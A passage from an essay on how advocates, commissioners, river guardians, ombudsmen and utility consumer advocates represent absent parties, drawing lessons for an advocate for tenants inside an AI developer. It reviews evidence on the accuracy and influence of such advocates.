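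When researchers can't reach the author of a text, they sometimes rely on the author's community. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a study of tweets in African American Vernacular English and general American English, used the most common label among community members as the reference. But the study's raters, who came from inside and outside the community, agreed with one another only weakly (κ = 0.32). This makes it hard to say what would count as an accurate judgment by an advocate for such a community.

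Li and colleagues found that matching people by gender, age and race raised the F1 score by just 0.04, which is a little discouraging for a developer who hopes to find the tenant an advocate this way. The study didn't match people by experience, however. Someone who has spent a winter in a damp flat might understand the tenant much better than someone who only shares her gender, age and race.

### What patients' relatives get wrong

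Medicine has the most evidence on how often substituted judgment succeeds, because doctors have long relied on it from surrogates, usually the patient's spouse or child. Researchers test surrogates' accuracy by asking healthy or still competent people what treatment they would want in an imagined illness, and separately asking their surrogates to guess the answers.

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarise a 2006 systematic review of 16 studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios, most of them about life-saving treatment. Surrogates correctly predicted which treatment the patient would want about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than the next of kin the law would have appointed. Several studies found that doctors were even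 less accurate.

A figure like 68 per cent means little unless we know how varied the patients' wishes were. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of imagined strokes, surrogates were right 96 per cent of the time about whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so guessing yes for every patient would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. The κ for this question, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.18. It was −0.02 for whether patients would join a certain kind of clinical trial, a question that divided them.

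Shalowitz and colleagues deliberately made a similar comparison. From opinion surveys, they derived a rule that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise doesn't. In the scenarios where they could test it, the rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and the surrogates in 78.4 per cent. Knowing the patient apparently made surrogates no more accurate, on average, than a rule that treats every patient alike. However, these scenarios were relatively easy, and the rule always fails people who would want treatment even in a permanent coma, whereas a wife may know that her husband is one of them.

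Anyone testing an advocate should also compare the advocate's accuracy with that of a simple rule. Suppose the lawyer correctly predicts tenants' verdicts on 80 per cent of letters. If tenants object to every letter that gives no date for repairs, and that rule alone correctly predicts 80 per cent of verdicts, the company may not need her for this job.

Later studies of surrogates have found much the same. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews studies in which the imagined patient has lost mental capacity, and reports median agreement of 71 per cent, with a range of 33 to 100 per cent. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over, whose partners had answered the same questions about the end of life. Depending on the question, between 35 and 81 per cent gave exactly the same answer as their partner.

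More than 80 per cent of these people thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Those who felt surest about their partner's general wishes did better than those who felt unsure, but only by about two thirds of a question out of eleven. People were worst at judging how much their partner cared about choosing where to die. About 42 per cent got the general direction wrong, and those who believed they knew their partner's wishes were wrong about as often.

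The Swiss answers also show that the strength of a preference is harder to judge than its direction. On average, people could tell whether something was important to their partner for 8.6 of the 11 general wishes, but they picked the exact level of importance for only 5.1. This should worry a preference utilitarian, because calculating a weighted sum of utilities requires knowing how much each party stands to lose, and people who had shared a home for years often knew only which way their partner leaned.

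### Imagining and asking

Advocates might judge more accurately if they were told to try harder to see things from the other side. *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), by the psychologists Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley, tested this idea in 25 experiments. Participants tried to judge emotions from faces, tell genuine smiles from fake ones, detect lies and predict what their spouses would enjoy. The experimenters told some of them to put themselves in the other person's place.

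Most people in a preliminary survey expected that telling participants to imagine another person's point of view would make their judgments more accurate, but it didn't. If anything, the instruction slightly lowered accuracy, and it sometimes made people more confident. Participants who followed it relied less on their own opinions, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. In the last experiment, people who talked to the other person became more accurate, while people who only imagined that person's point of view did not. Eyal and her colleagues concluded that understanding someone requires getting new information, and that thinking harder about what one already knows isn't enough.

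This fits the results for political groups, where trying to predict Republicans' views was hardly more accurate than giving one's own. It also suggests that telling ordinary raters to "consider how the tenant would feel" is not enough, because they still won't know that she has just paid for a child's inhaler. The instruction may make raters kinder, though, which could be worth having.

The medical evidence is mixed on whether hearing from patients makes surrogates more accurate. The review that Shalowitz and colleagues summarise found that surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists two small studies from the 1990s with the opposite result. One linked earlier discussion with a 29 per cent increase in accuracy. In the other, surrogates were more accurate after listening to the patient talk about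 her values with a researcher.

The topics people discuss probably explain part of this. A husband who once said he didn't want to be "a vegetable" has told his wife very little about whether he would want antibiotics for pneumonia. The lawyer should therefore show tenants actual letters, because a general conversation about landlords may make her more confident without making her better informed.

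### Influence without accuracy

An advocate can change a decision even if she misjudges the people she speaks for. The best-known evidence comes from Future Design, a Japanese research programme that asks some participants in a decision to speak for future generations.

In *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues had students play a game in groups of three. Each group chose between an option that paid it more but reduced what later groups could earn, and a sustainable option that paid it less but left later groups' earnings intact. In some groups, the experimenters asked one member to represent the later groups. Of the groups with a representative, 60 per cent chose the sustainable option, compared with 28 per cent of those without one.

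This is a large effect for such a simple measure, but the representative had one of three seats and could argue with the other two members face to face. An advocate who makes one in twenty of a developer's comparisons and never meets the other raters would probably have much less influence.

The method has also been used outside the laboratory. *Reconciling Intergenerational Conflicts with Imaginary Future Generations* (Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues, 2019) describes how the town of Yahaba asked some residents to plan as if they were living there in 2060, and others to plan as themselves. The two kinds of group set different priorities, then negotiated a common plan.

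Neither study tested whether the speakers were right about what future people would want. In the laboratory they could hardly be wrong, since the experimenters had decided that later groups would want more money. In Yahaba nobody could know, because many of the people who will live there in 2060 were not yet born, and the rest couldn't say what they would want by then. A resident who pretended to be living in 2060 may have described those people's wishes well, or may have described her own with added authority.

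A developer has to measure influence and accuracy separately. If the assistant's letters change after the lawyer joins, she has influence, but only the tenants can say whether they wanted that change. An advocate with a lot of influence and a wrong idea of what tenants want could leave them worse off than if they had no advocate.

### Whose advocates can anyone check?

| Absent party | What a developer can compare the advocate's claims with | What remains unchecked |
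|---|---|---|
| Tenants | Tenants' own ratings of the same letters | Very little |
| People looking for a flat | Answers from a sample of them | Effects that none of them has noticed |
| A ten-year-old | What she says she wants | Whether it is good for her |
| A grandmother with dementia | Earlier statements, her present behaviour and the wishes of similar people | What she would choose now if she could |
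| A two-year-old | Her health, and perhaps her opinion as an adult | What she would have wanted in a different childhood |
| A cat | Which room it chooses, and signs of stress or illness | How it would weigh a vet's visit against a later illness |
| The people of 2090 | Nothing until long after the decision | Almost everything beyond basic needs |

Advocates are least needed where their accuracy is easiest to check. A developer that can find enough tenants to test the lawyer properly can also ask those tenants what they think of the letters. The lawyer is still useful because tenants can't rate every letter, and a test on fifty letters may justify trusting her on thousands of others. The developer could also use such tests to monitor her after hiring her.

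The medical studies are less reassuring about the grandmother's case than they seem. They compare surrogates' guesses with what competent people say about an imagined illness, and nobody knows how well those answers match what the same people would want once they were ill. The toddler will form an opinion too late to change the repair, and the repair may have affected that opinion. Someone who grew up healthy in a dry flat may be glad of the repair, but she can't say what her life would have been like without it.

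An advocate who says that a cat prefers a warm room can test this by letting the cat choose between a warm room and a cooler one. The cat's choice has the same status as a tenant's rating.

An advocate for the people of 2090 can't test her claims about them, but she could test her method on people alive today. She would use only what was known in 1960 to predict what tenants in the 2020s would care about, then compare her predictions with surveys. She would find it hard to ignore what she knows about the present, but a language model trained only on texts from before 1960 wouldn't have that knowledge. Its mistakes might suggest how far ahead anyone can speak for others.

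## What have offices for future people and rivers achieved?

Several governments have appointed advocates for future people, although nobody can ask those people whether their advocates have understood them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, and Israel and Hungary once had similar officials. New Zealand has guardians who speak for a river. These officials have mostly dealt with roads, power stations and planning permission, but they had to influence organisations far more powerful than they were, as an advocate inside an AI company would.

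### The Welsh Act and its commissioner

Under the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, public bodies must meet present needs without making it harder for future generations to meet theirs. The Act applies to 55 public bodies, including councils and health boards, according to the *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) from Future Generations Wales, the commissioner's office. Each body sets its own objectives, which must serve seven national goals, such as a healthier Wales, a more equal Wales and a thriving Welsh language. It should also think long term, prevent problems before they grow, involve the people concerned, work with others, and check that its aims fit together.

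The First Minister, who heads the Welsh Government, appoints the commissioner. Sophie Howe held the post until January 2023, and Derek Walker holds it now. Section 18 of the Act requires the commissioner to promote sustainable development and encourage public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. The commissioner can advise them, do research and monitor their progress, but can't veto a decision or fine anyone.

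The commissioner seldom has to guess what future people want, because the Act sets the goals. Those goals draw heavily on "The Wales We Want", a national conversation in which thousands of people took part, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *A Senedd for Future Generations* (2026). No future people could take part. It is a safe guess that people in 2090 will want good health, but the Welsh language is a harder case for a preference utilitarian. The number of people who will want it to thrive depends partly on how many children learn it now, so public bodies that pursue this goal help create the preference they are supposed to serve.

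The commissioner's latest annual report opens with a foreword by "Ameerah", an imaginary ten-year-old living in Wales in 2050, who thanks today's leaders for being bold and says they made her life better. The office wrote her words, and a real ten-year-old in 2050 might have complaints.

### The section 20 review

The commissioner's strongest power comes from section 20 of the Act, which lets him investigate how a public body takes account of the long term and make recommendations. The body has to take part, give him evidence and respond to his recommendations. Under the Act it should follow them unless it is satisfied that it has a good reason not to, or prefers another course. Since the body judges its own reasons, the commissioner can't force it to comply.

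The fullest account of how this has worked is *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a cross-party review of the Act's first ten years by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh Parliament. Walker told the committee that section 20 was "not a strong power", although it was the strongest he had. By March 2026 commissioners had used it only twice, both times under Howe. One review looked at how nine public bodies bought goods and services, and the other at the internal workings of the Welsh Government.

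Howe said that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to make a body act. But the Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the committee that reviews used a lot of resources and that it was unclear whether they had changed anything. Both could be right, since looking only at completed reviews would miss the cases where the threat alone was enough.

Walker announced a third review, Project Ynni (*ynni* is Welsh for energy), in July 2026, as reported in Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026). It examines how ministers and public bodies plan energy, and whether communities get a fair share of the benefits. Walker planned to gather views over the summer and settle the exact focus in October.

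A similar power would give the housing lawyer more authority than any advocate appears to have at an AI company today. She could require the training team to give her 500 letters the assistant had written to tenants. She could then recommend that such letters include a date for repairs, and the team would have to reply in writing. But the team could reply that it had considered her recommendation and preferred its current approach.

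### What the Senedd committee found

The committee took evidence from May to December 2025 and heard from nearly 350 members of the public. Its main finding was that public bodies had put the Act into practice too slowly and unevenly. Few members of the public knew about the Act, though they liked its aims once they heard them explained. They cared most about whether public bodies listened to them, and mostly felt unheard. In the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026), the news release about the report, the committee's chair complained that public bodies were still "reaching for short-term fixes".

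The people responsible for the system largely agreed. Walker told the committee that Wales was not on track to meet its seven goals, and in the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*, he said he had been "frustrated at progress". The Auditor General for Wales, who examines public bodies' work under the Act, found that the Act was changing conversations and influencing plans, but that some bodies had given it little or no explicit thought.

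Much of the effort has gone into paperwork. Local partnerships of public bodies must assess well-being in their area and publish a plan every five years, and the Vale of Glamorgan Council said preparing these documents took up nearly half of each five-year cycle. Public bodies don't have to send the commissioner their objectives, plans or annual reports, and Walker asked the committee to make this a legal duty. He also said he could not assess progress towards the bodies' objectives because there was no common framework for setting and measuring them. An advocate at an AI company would have the same problem if each product team chose its own test of whether it was treating tenants well.

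The Institute of Welsh Affairs warned the committee about "future-generations washing", or using the Act's language while continuing to undermine its aims. An AI company could do the same with a principle about being considerate to tenants.

It's hard to tell what difference the Act has made to Wales. The best-known decision associated with it came in 2019, when the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled a motorway relief road near Newport that Howe had opposed. According to an opinion piece on the news site Nation.Cymru, he cancelled it because of its cost and its effect on the environment. Howe's arguments may have helped, but his government might have cancelled the road over its cost anyway. Several witnesses told the Senedd committee that they couldn't trace particular decisions to the Act with any certainty. They also pointed out that Brexit, the pandemic and the rising cost of living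 had drawn attention away from long-term goals.

### Regulators, champions and promoters

Walker told the committee that his own post was the weakest type of commissioner. His deputy, Marie Brousseau Navarro, distinguished three types, which would also apply to advocates at an AI company.

| Type | What the commissioner does | Examples | What the housing lawyer would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Sets legal standards and checks that organisations meet them | Welsh Language Commissioner, Information Commissioner | Stop the release of a model whose letters misstate notice periods |
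| Champion | Supports a particular group and protects its rights | Children's Commissioner, Older People's Commissioner | Argue for tenants whenever the company makes a decision that affects them |
| Promoter | Encourages and advises organisations, rather like a coach | Future Generations Commissioner | Teach the company's staff to think about tenants |

In law the commissioner is a promoter who works daily with the public bodies, although his office calls him a "guardian for future generations", which suggests a champion. A promoter needs the goodwill of the organisations he works with, which an advocate sometimes has to risk. An AI company looking for an inexpensive advocate would probably choose a promoter.

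Before the commissioner could become a champion of future people, somebody would have to decide what present people owe them. Champions usually rely on a declaration of rights, as the Children's Commissioner can rely on the United Nations convention on children's rights. The United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in 2024, but it is not binding.

### Persuasion or enforcement?

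Critics repeatedly told the Senedd committee that the Act lacked effective means of enforcement. Environmental groups noted that nobody had successfully used it to challenge a public body's decision. Campaigners had tried and failed to use it against planning permission for fast-food outlets. The association of Welsh councils said the Act doesn't specify consequences for policies that fail to advance its goals.

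Caer Smyth of Cardiff University thought the Act had more legal force than people supposed. For example, a court could probably review whether a council had taken account of the five ways of working. But these duties are about procedure. If a council approved a burger bar without considering children's health, a judge might make it reconsider, but the council could still approve the burger bar after taking their health into account.

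Several people who knew the system well defended persuasion. They included Howe and the Auditor General, as well as Jane Davidson, a former minister who was one of the Act's original proponents. They wanted public bodies to change how they think, and doubted that punishment would achieve this. Others warned that strict enforcement would replace collaboration with compliance. An official who expects the commissioner to sue her is unlikely to ask him for advice or admit that a project is going badly.

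This is a serious argument, although the commissioner might otherwise take some of the organisations that made it to court. The Welsh NHS Confederation, for instance, preferred the current approach, while the Auditor General said the health system still had more to do. The leader of Monmouthshire County Council said the commissioner had given helpful support but should also challenge public bodies more.

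Ten years of encouragement have evidently not been enough to make public bodies put the long term first, but lawsuits might not have worked better. A judge would have struggled, for example, to settle the argument over whether to reserve money for prevention, such as work that keeps people out of hospital. Walker had recommended that the Welsh Government do so, and in 2025 the Auditor General asked it to explore other ways of encouraging such spending as well. The government rejected the Auditor General's recommendation, partly because reserving money would leave councils and other bodies less free to manage their own budgets.

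The committee recommended that the next Welsh Government consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges against decisions that conflict with the Act's principles and goals. It recommended nothing stronger because it feared damaging the commissioner's relationship with public bodies. Howe had suggested a narrower power to go to court when a body failed to comply with the requirements of a section 20 review. Jane Hutt, the minister responsible at the time, saw no need to change enforcement and said the government had deliberately chosen not to give people legally enforceable rights under the Act.

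### Who pays for a review

The committee took a firmer view of the commissioner's funding. The Welsh Government funds him, although it is one of the bodies he is supposed to scrutinise. Reviews of public bodies cost extra, and his office used to save up for them. After a change in accounting rules, it can no longer hold reserves, so he depends on ministers to fund them.

The Senedd committee called this unacceptable and asked for a quick solution. It also worried that a commissioner who relies on ministers for his budget may be less candid with them. In the longer term, it wanted the next government to consider having the Senedd appoint and fund the commissioner directly, and hoped the law would change by early 2029, in time for Walker's successor. The choice of commissioners has also drawn criticism. The opinion piece on Nation.Cymru calls both Howe and Walker insiders of the Labour Party,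 which was in government when each was appointed.

Walker announced his energy review four months after the committee's report, so the funding problem evidently didn't make reviews impossible. But the arrangement can do harm even if the office keeps its funding, because a commissioner might choose a cheaper or less embarrassing subject and nobody outside his office would know.

### The call to pause AI data centres

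In November 2026, Commissioner Walker called on the Welsh Government to stop approving new AI data centres until it had national guidance and safeguards in place (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*).

According to Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales* (2026), Wales had about 154 megawatts of data centre capacity in 2024. Five planned sites would add roughly 1,450 megawatts, more than nine times as much. Welsh planning policy doesn't explicitly mention data centres, and councils generally consider applications one at a time. A council can therefore approve a site that looks reasonable without considering how all five would affect the electricity grid. Shipton's *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales* (2026) reports that the Welsh countryside charity CPRW supported a pause on new data centres until somebody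 had assessed their combined effect on the environment.

The Welsh Government does not appear to have responded publicly to the call by early December. It had already "called in" an application for a huge data centre in Cardiff, so that ministers would decide it instead of the council, less than 24 hours before the council's planning committee was due to meet (Shipton, 2026, *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government*). But that was more than a week before reports of Walker's call, so it can't have been a response to it. In July, Senedd Research had reported that Adam Price, a cabinet minister, considered it crucial for Wales to benefit from hosting data centres.

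An advocate for future people ought to notice this kind of problem, because no single application is to blame for it and many of the people affected are too young to object or not yet born. However, future people may also benefit from the data centres, for instance if AI helps to find a treatment for dementia. The UK government expects the two AI zones it is promoting in Wales to support at least 8,400 jobs, though that includes temporary ones, and a Scottish countryside charity thinks such estimates are unreliable. A preference utilitarian would count the benefits as well as the electricity and water used. A pause to work out the total is easier to defend than a permanent ban, but Walker can only ask for a pause, not order one.

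### Israel's commissioner, who could delay a bill

Israel gave its commissioner more power. In 2001 its parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations and appointed a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, to lead it. He could give an opinion on bills in a dozen fields, including the environment, health, education and technology, but not on defence bills. He could also demand information from public bodies.

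His real influence came from a rule that Knesset committees had to give him a reasonable period to prepare his opinion before they went ahead. A bill with a deadline could fail if he needed three more weeks to study it, so legislators who wanted to avoid a delay had a reason to consult him early and change the bill. This gave him something close to a veto over urgent legislation, although the law never described it as one.

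The Knesset didn't replace Shoham when his term ended in 2006, and it formally abolished the office a few years later. Members had complained about the cost and about an official interfering with their work. Two academics, Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor MacKillop, cited the case to the Senedd committee as a warning against overly powerful commissioners.

The warning is reasonable, but one case isn't enough to tell which feature of the office led to its abolition. A cheaper commission with the same powers might have survived. Its place within the Knesset may also have mattered, because the legislators whose work it delayed also decided whether it continued. At first they could stop its work without a vote by leaving the post empty.

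Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future, made up of its own members, since 1993. The committee examines a government report on the future in each electoral term and supports other committees instead of competing with them, according to Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales. Walker would like the Senedd to set up a similar committee, which he would advise much as the Auditor General advises the public accounts committee. The Finnish committee has lasted more than thirty years, perhaps because members of parliament accept a committee of colleagues more readily than a judge who delays their bills. Its supporting role may also limit what it can do when other members don't want to listen.

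### Hungary's ombudsman for future generations

Hungary combined advocacy with the powers of an ombudsman. Its parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, as commissioner for future generations in 2008. He could investigate environmental threats, call on those responsible to stop, ask for official decisions to be suspended and join court cases. For example, he opposed plans for a straw-burning power station near the vineyards of Tokaj.

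With these powers, Fülöp didn't have to rely on encouraging public bodies to act, whereas the Welsh commissioner still does. People who lived near a polluting factory could also bring him evidence of harm that would continue for decades, so their complaints helped future people too.

His office lasted less than four years. Hungary adopted a new constitution, and at the start of 2012 it replaced its separate parliamentary commissioners with a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. One of the new commissioner's deputies looks after future generations. The deputy can propose an investigation or a court case, but the commissioner decides whether to go ahead.

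Hungary's case differs from Israel's. The government reorganised the other ombudsmen at the same time, so it may have had no particular quarrel with Fülöp's work. The reason makes little difference to the people he represented. The post still formally exists, but whether it achieves anything depends on how much a superior with many other duties cares about it.

An AI company could do the same to the housing lawyer without dismissing her, by moving her into a general "trust and safety" department whose head decides which of her concerns to raise. The company could still truthfully say that it employed a tenants' advocate.

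### The Whanganui and the Ganges

In March 2017 New Zealand and India gave rivers the legal status of a person, New Zealand by an Act of Parliament and India through a court in the state of Uttarakhand. Since rivers can't speak or sign anything, each country also had to name people to act for them.

Māori communities on the Whanganui River had been contesting the government's control of it since the 1870s. The 2017 Act settled their claim. It recognises the river, from the mountains to the sea, as a living whole called Te Awa Tupua and creates an office, Te Pou Tupua, to speak in its name. Two people share the office. The Māori tribes with interests in the river nominate one, and the government nominates the other. Both must act for the river, not for whoever nominated them.

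The guardians can rely on a strategy group of tribes, councils, environmental groups and businesses that use the river. Officials who make certain decisions about the river must recognise its status and a set of values written into the Act. The government also put NZ$30 million into a fund for the river's health and promised the guardians NZ$200,000 a year towards their costs for twenty years, so they don't have to ask each new minister for the money to do their job.

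The Act left existing rights in place, including those of a hydroelectric scheme that diverts water from the river's upper reaches. So far, its effects are easier to see in how people make decisions than in the river's condition. For example, the river's values have guided the redevelopment of Whanganui's port. It would be harder to show that the fish are better off. A preference utilitarian would want to know that, and also whether the people who live by the river are better off.

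In India, the High Court of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and its tributary the Yamuna to be legal persons. The case was about officials who had failed to act against illegal building or to set up a board to manage the Ganges. The court named three guardians, all serving officials with other jobs: the director of the national programme for cleaning the Ganges, the state's chief secretary and its advocate general.

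Choosing these officials created a conflict of interest. The chief secretary runs the state's administration, and the advocate general is the state's lawyer. If the state let sewage into the river, the advocate general would have to represent both the river and the state in the same lawsuit.

The state appealed instead of testing this arrangement. It argued that the rivers also flow through other states, where its officials had no authority, and asked who would have to pay if flood victims sued the river. These were fair questions that the court had not answered. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling in July 2017, less than four months after it was made.

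The two cases differ in too many ways to show that independent guardians caused the better result. New Zealand had spent years negotiating with the people who cared most about the river, while the Indian court created its guardians in a single judgment and gave them no budget. But the conflict of interest would have been a problem even if the Indian guardians had been well funded, and Morris and Peng were right to want guardians who are independent of those whose conduct is at issue.

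### An advocate inside an AI developer

An AI company can get rid of an advocate more easily than a parliament can, because it only has to let a contract expire, while the Knesset had to change a law to abolish its commission. The housing lawyer should therefore be careful about asking for a veto. If she could delay any model indefinitely, the company would have a strong reason to replace her the first time a competitor was about to release a better one.

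A short delay might be safer. The company could let her postpone a release once, for ten working days, if she has found a specific harm to tenants. This would give the training team a reason to consult her early, as Shoham's power gave legislators a reason to consult him, and the company would know in advance how long she could hold up a release. It might still find ten days intolerable, but it would have less reason to abolish her post.

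For everything else, she could have the Welsh commissioner's right to an answer, with some of its gaps filled. The company would send her its plans and a sample of letters without being asked. If it rejected her recommendation about repair dates, it would have to publish its reason and the share of letters that gave a date. "We take tenants' concerns seriously" would not count as an answer. The company could still refuse, so this might not achieve much, but its refusal would be harder to ignore if published with that figure.

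The advocate's budget should not come from the team whose work she audits. The company could commit the money for several years at the start, as New Zealand's government did for the Whanganui, and let her save part of it for a large investigation. An annual budget would give her a reason to avoid annoying anyone before renewal. The company shouldn't give the job to its general counsel, who would have to defend the company if tenants sued.

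These rules won't protect an advocate if nobody would object to her removal. The Whanganui's guardians are backed by communities that contested control of the river for more than a century and would certainly notice if the government stopped paying. If the company let the housing lawyer go, a tenants' union could publicly ask why. The people of 2090 and the cat can't protest, so their advocates most need protection in the company's written rules. They are also the least likely to have anyone who will insist on it.

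## What can ombudsmen and public advocates do?

Even if an AI company employed the housing lawyer and protected her job, a tenant who had received a misleading letter would have nobody to complain to. An ombudsman could take that complaint. A public advocate instead argues for a whole group of people, before anyone makes a decision that affects them. Both roles are older than commissioners for future generations, and there are better figures on what they achieve.

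### How an ombudsman works

A classical ombudsman is independent of the public bodies she investigates. Like the Welsh commissioner, she can recommend remedies but can't force anyone to adopt them. Sweden created the first such office in 1809.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates European Union institutions. The European Parliament elected her, so she doesn't owe her job to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which many complaints are about. People must first try to settle the matter with the institution concerned. If that fails, Anjinho's staff check that the complaint falls within her powers, ask the institution for an explanation and examine its documents. In 2025 a subcontractor complained that the Commission's delays had left him unpaid for work he had finished the previous October. After Anjinho opened an inquiry, the Commission apologised and paid him with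 interest, according to her *Annual Report 2025*.

EU institutions accept most of the European Ombudsman's proposals. According to the Ombudsman's *Annual Activity Report of the Authorising Officer by Delegation* (2026), they responded positively to 70 of the 97 proposals made in cases closed in 2024, or 72 per cent. The figure was 82 per cent a year earlier, and the Ombudsman reported 79 per cent for cases closed in 2019.

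Institutions accepted 89 per cent of proposed solutions to particular cases and 78 per cent of suggestions for improvement. Both rates are above the overall average, so institutions must have accepted formal recommendations less often, and the office calls those responses "disappointing". A recommendation usually comes with a public finding of maladministration, and by then the institution has a position to defend. For example, the Commission refused to release a report on risks at the social network X, and did not change its position when Anjinho recommended that it reconsider. In May 2026, about twenty months after the inquiry began, she could only close it and confirm her finding (Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*).

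The rate at which institutions accept an ombudsman's proposals is an imperfect measure of influence. An ombudsman can raise the rate by asking for less, and an institution can accept a proposal and then do little about it. But the rate also misses successes that take years. For example, the European Ombudsman investigated the European Commission's dealings with tobacco lobbyists in 2016 and praised the Commission's reforms in 2025.

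### Ombudsmen inside companies

Many companies and universities employ a different kind of ombudsman, who listens to employees or students in confidence, explains their options and sometimes mediates. She can warn managers about a pattern of complaints, but she doesn't usually formally investigate or publish findings about individual cases.

An AI company could appoint an ombudsman quite cheaply, and an engineer worried about letters to tenants might talk to the ombudsman. But the tenant needs someone who can demand the company's records and publish the findings. The public offices that politicians proposed in 2026 would come closer to meeting that need.

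Neither kind of ombudsman is strictly an advocate, because both are supposed to be impartial. If the landlord's letter was accurate, an ombudsman would have to tell the tenant so.

### Turning a complaint into training data

Even an AI company's own users can find it hard to get a complaint taken seriously. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions, some of whom had received sexual content they hadn't asked for. The users said the companies deflected responsibility and offered no meaningful remedy. The interviewees came from online communities devoted to AI companions, so the interviews can't show how common this is. A tenant is in a worse position because she isn't a customer.

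Suppose a landlord uses an AI assistant to write a letter, and the letter tells a tenant to leave within two weeks, although the law gives her two months. She complains to the AI company, gets a standard reply and goes to an ombudsman. The ombudsman asks for the landlord's request and the assistant's draft, because the landlord may have changed the date himself. If the assistant made the mistake, the ombudsman's staff write 50 similar requests with different towns, rents and tones, and ask the company to run them through the assistant. Nine of the 50 letters misstate the notice period.

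The company can now use some of the requests from the complaint as a permanent test for each new version of the model. For the others, it can pair each faulty letter with a corrected one and add the pairs to the comparisons that train the reward model. It should keep the two sets separate, or a good test result may only mean that the model has memorised the answers.

The company would then publish a reply. *FeedbackLogs* (Barker, Kallina and colleagues, 2023) describes a template that would suit this purpose. Developers record whom they consulted and why, what that person said, which changes they considered, which they chose and how it affected their measurements. In its reply to the tenant, the company might say that it had added 400 pairs of letters and that the error rate had fallen from 18 to 2 per cent. The template would need one change, because each record begins with developers asking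 for feedback, whereas the tenant complained without being asked. The company should also log the complaints it rejects, since otherwise readers will see only its successes.

A complaint can report actual harm, such as a deposit the tenant paid on another flat because of the letter. However, complaints are a poor guide to how common a problem is, because confident people with good English probably complain more than others. They are also one-sided, since hardly any tenant will complain that a letter was too gentle. A company that trained only on tenants' complaints might produce an assistant that couldn't write a clear demand for unpaid rent. It would do better to use complaints to find faults, and a random sample of letters to decide how much each fault matters.

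An AI ombudsman would also need a good way to sort complaints. The European Ombudsman handled 54 per cent more complaints in 2025 than in 2024, partly because people were learning about the office from AI tools. Some of these tools gave bad advice, and inadmissible complaints rose by 86 per cent. In October the office began directing people who complained by email to an online form that explains what it can investigate. The share of complaints outside its powers then fell from about 67 to 47 per cent.

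### The tenant who never finds out

The tenant can complain about an AI company only if she knows that an AI wrote the letter and notices that something is wrong with it. Suppose an assistant writes 100,000 letters to tenants and misstates the notice period in 1,000 of them. Of the 1,000 tenants who receive those letters, suppose 100 realise that an AI was involved, 10 of those spot the mistake, and 2 of those complain to the ombudsman. The numbers are invented, but they show why a company shouldn't take few complaints as a sign that its letters are fine.

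Letting an AI ombudsman investigate without a complaint would be a better remedy than having the company label its drafts as AI-written, because a landlord can easily delete a label. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has this power and used it in 2025 to examine how 15 EU agencies handle staff who leave for jobs in the private sector. An AI ombudsman could similarly check the dates in a random sample of letters.

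That still leaves out people who never receive a letter, such as people looking for a flat who pay more because of AI advice to landlords. A parent could complain on behalf of a toddler in a damp bedroom, but people who will be living in 2090 cannot complain today.

### Consumer advocates in American electricity regulation

A public advocate doesn't have to wait for a complaint. The best-studied examples are the officials who represent electricity customers in American states.

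An electricity company often has no local competitor, so a state commission decides what it may charge. To raise its prices, the company presents evidence about its costs in a *rate review*, which resembles a trial. The commission sets the profit the company may earn on shareholders' money (the *return on equity*) and divides the costs among households, shops and factories. Ordinary customers are affected but could not realistically take part in such complex proceedings, as the National Council on Electricity Policy's *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates* explains. Allowing everyone to take part doesn't solve this. Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (2016) reports that large industrial and commercial customers dominated consumer representation in Ontario, which had no American-style public advocate.

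Since the early 1970s, 33 American states have passed laws creating publicly funded consumer advocates. *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) describes how they work. An advocate has a right to see everything the regulated company files with the regulatory commission. She can call her own witnesses and appeal to a court, but she has no vote. Her influence comes from a rule that the commission must base its decision on the evidence and explain why it preferred one position to another. If it ignores her evidence, a court may overturn the decision.

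In 2006, for example, the electricity company Commonwealth Edison asked regulators in Illinois for a return of 11 per cent. The Citizens Utility Board, which represents consumers there, hired an expert who used a different method and argued for much less. The regulators allowed 10.045 per cent, which was more than the board wanted but slightly less than the 10.19 per cent their own staff had recommended.

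### Do consumer advocates lower bills?

Fremeth and colleagues analysed all 1,349 major rate reviews of American electricity companies from 1980 to 2007. They accounted for lasting differences between states, so their estimates depend largely on what changed when a state created an advocate. They also had to account for the fact that companies choose when to ask for more money. If companies wait when they expect a hostile hearing, the reviews that do take place will understate how effective advocates are. In any given year, a company was 14 percentage points less likely to have a review if its state had an advocate.

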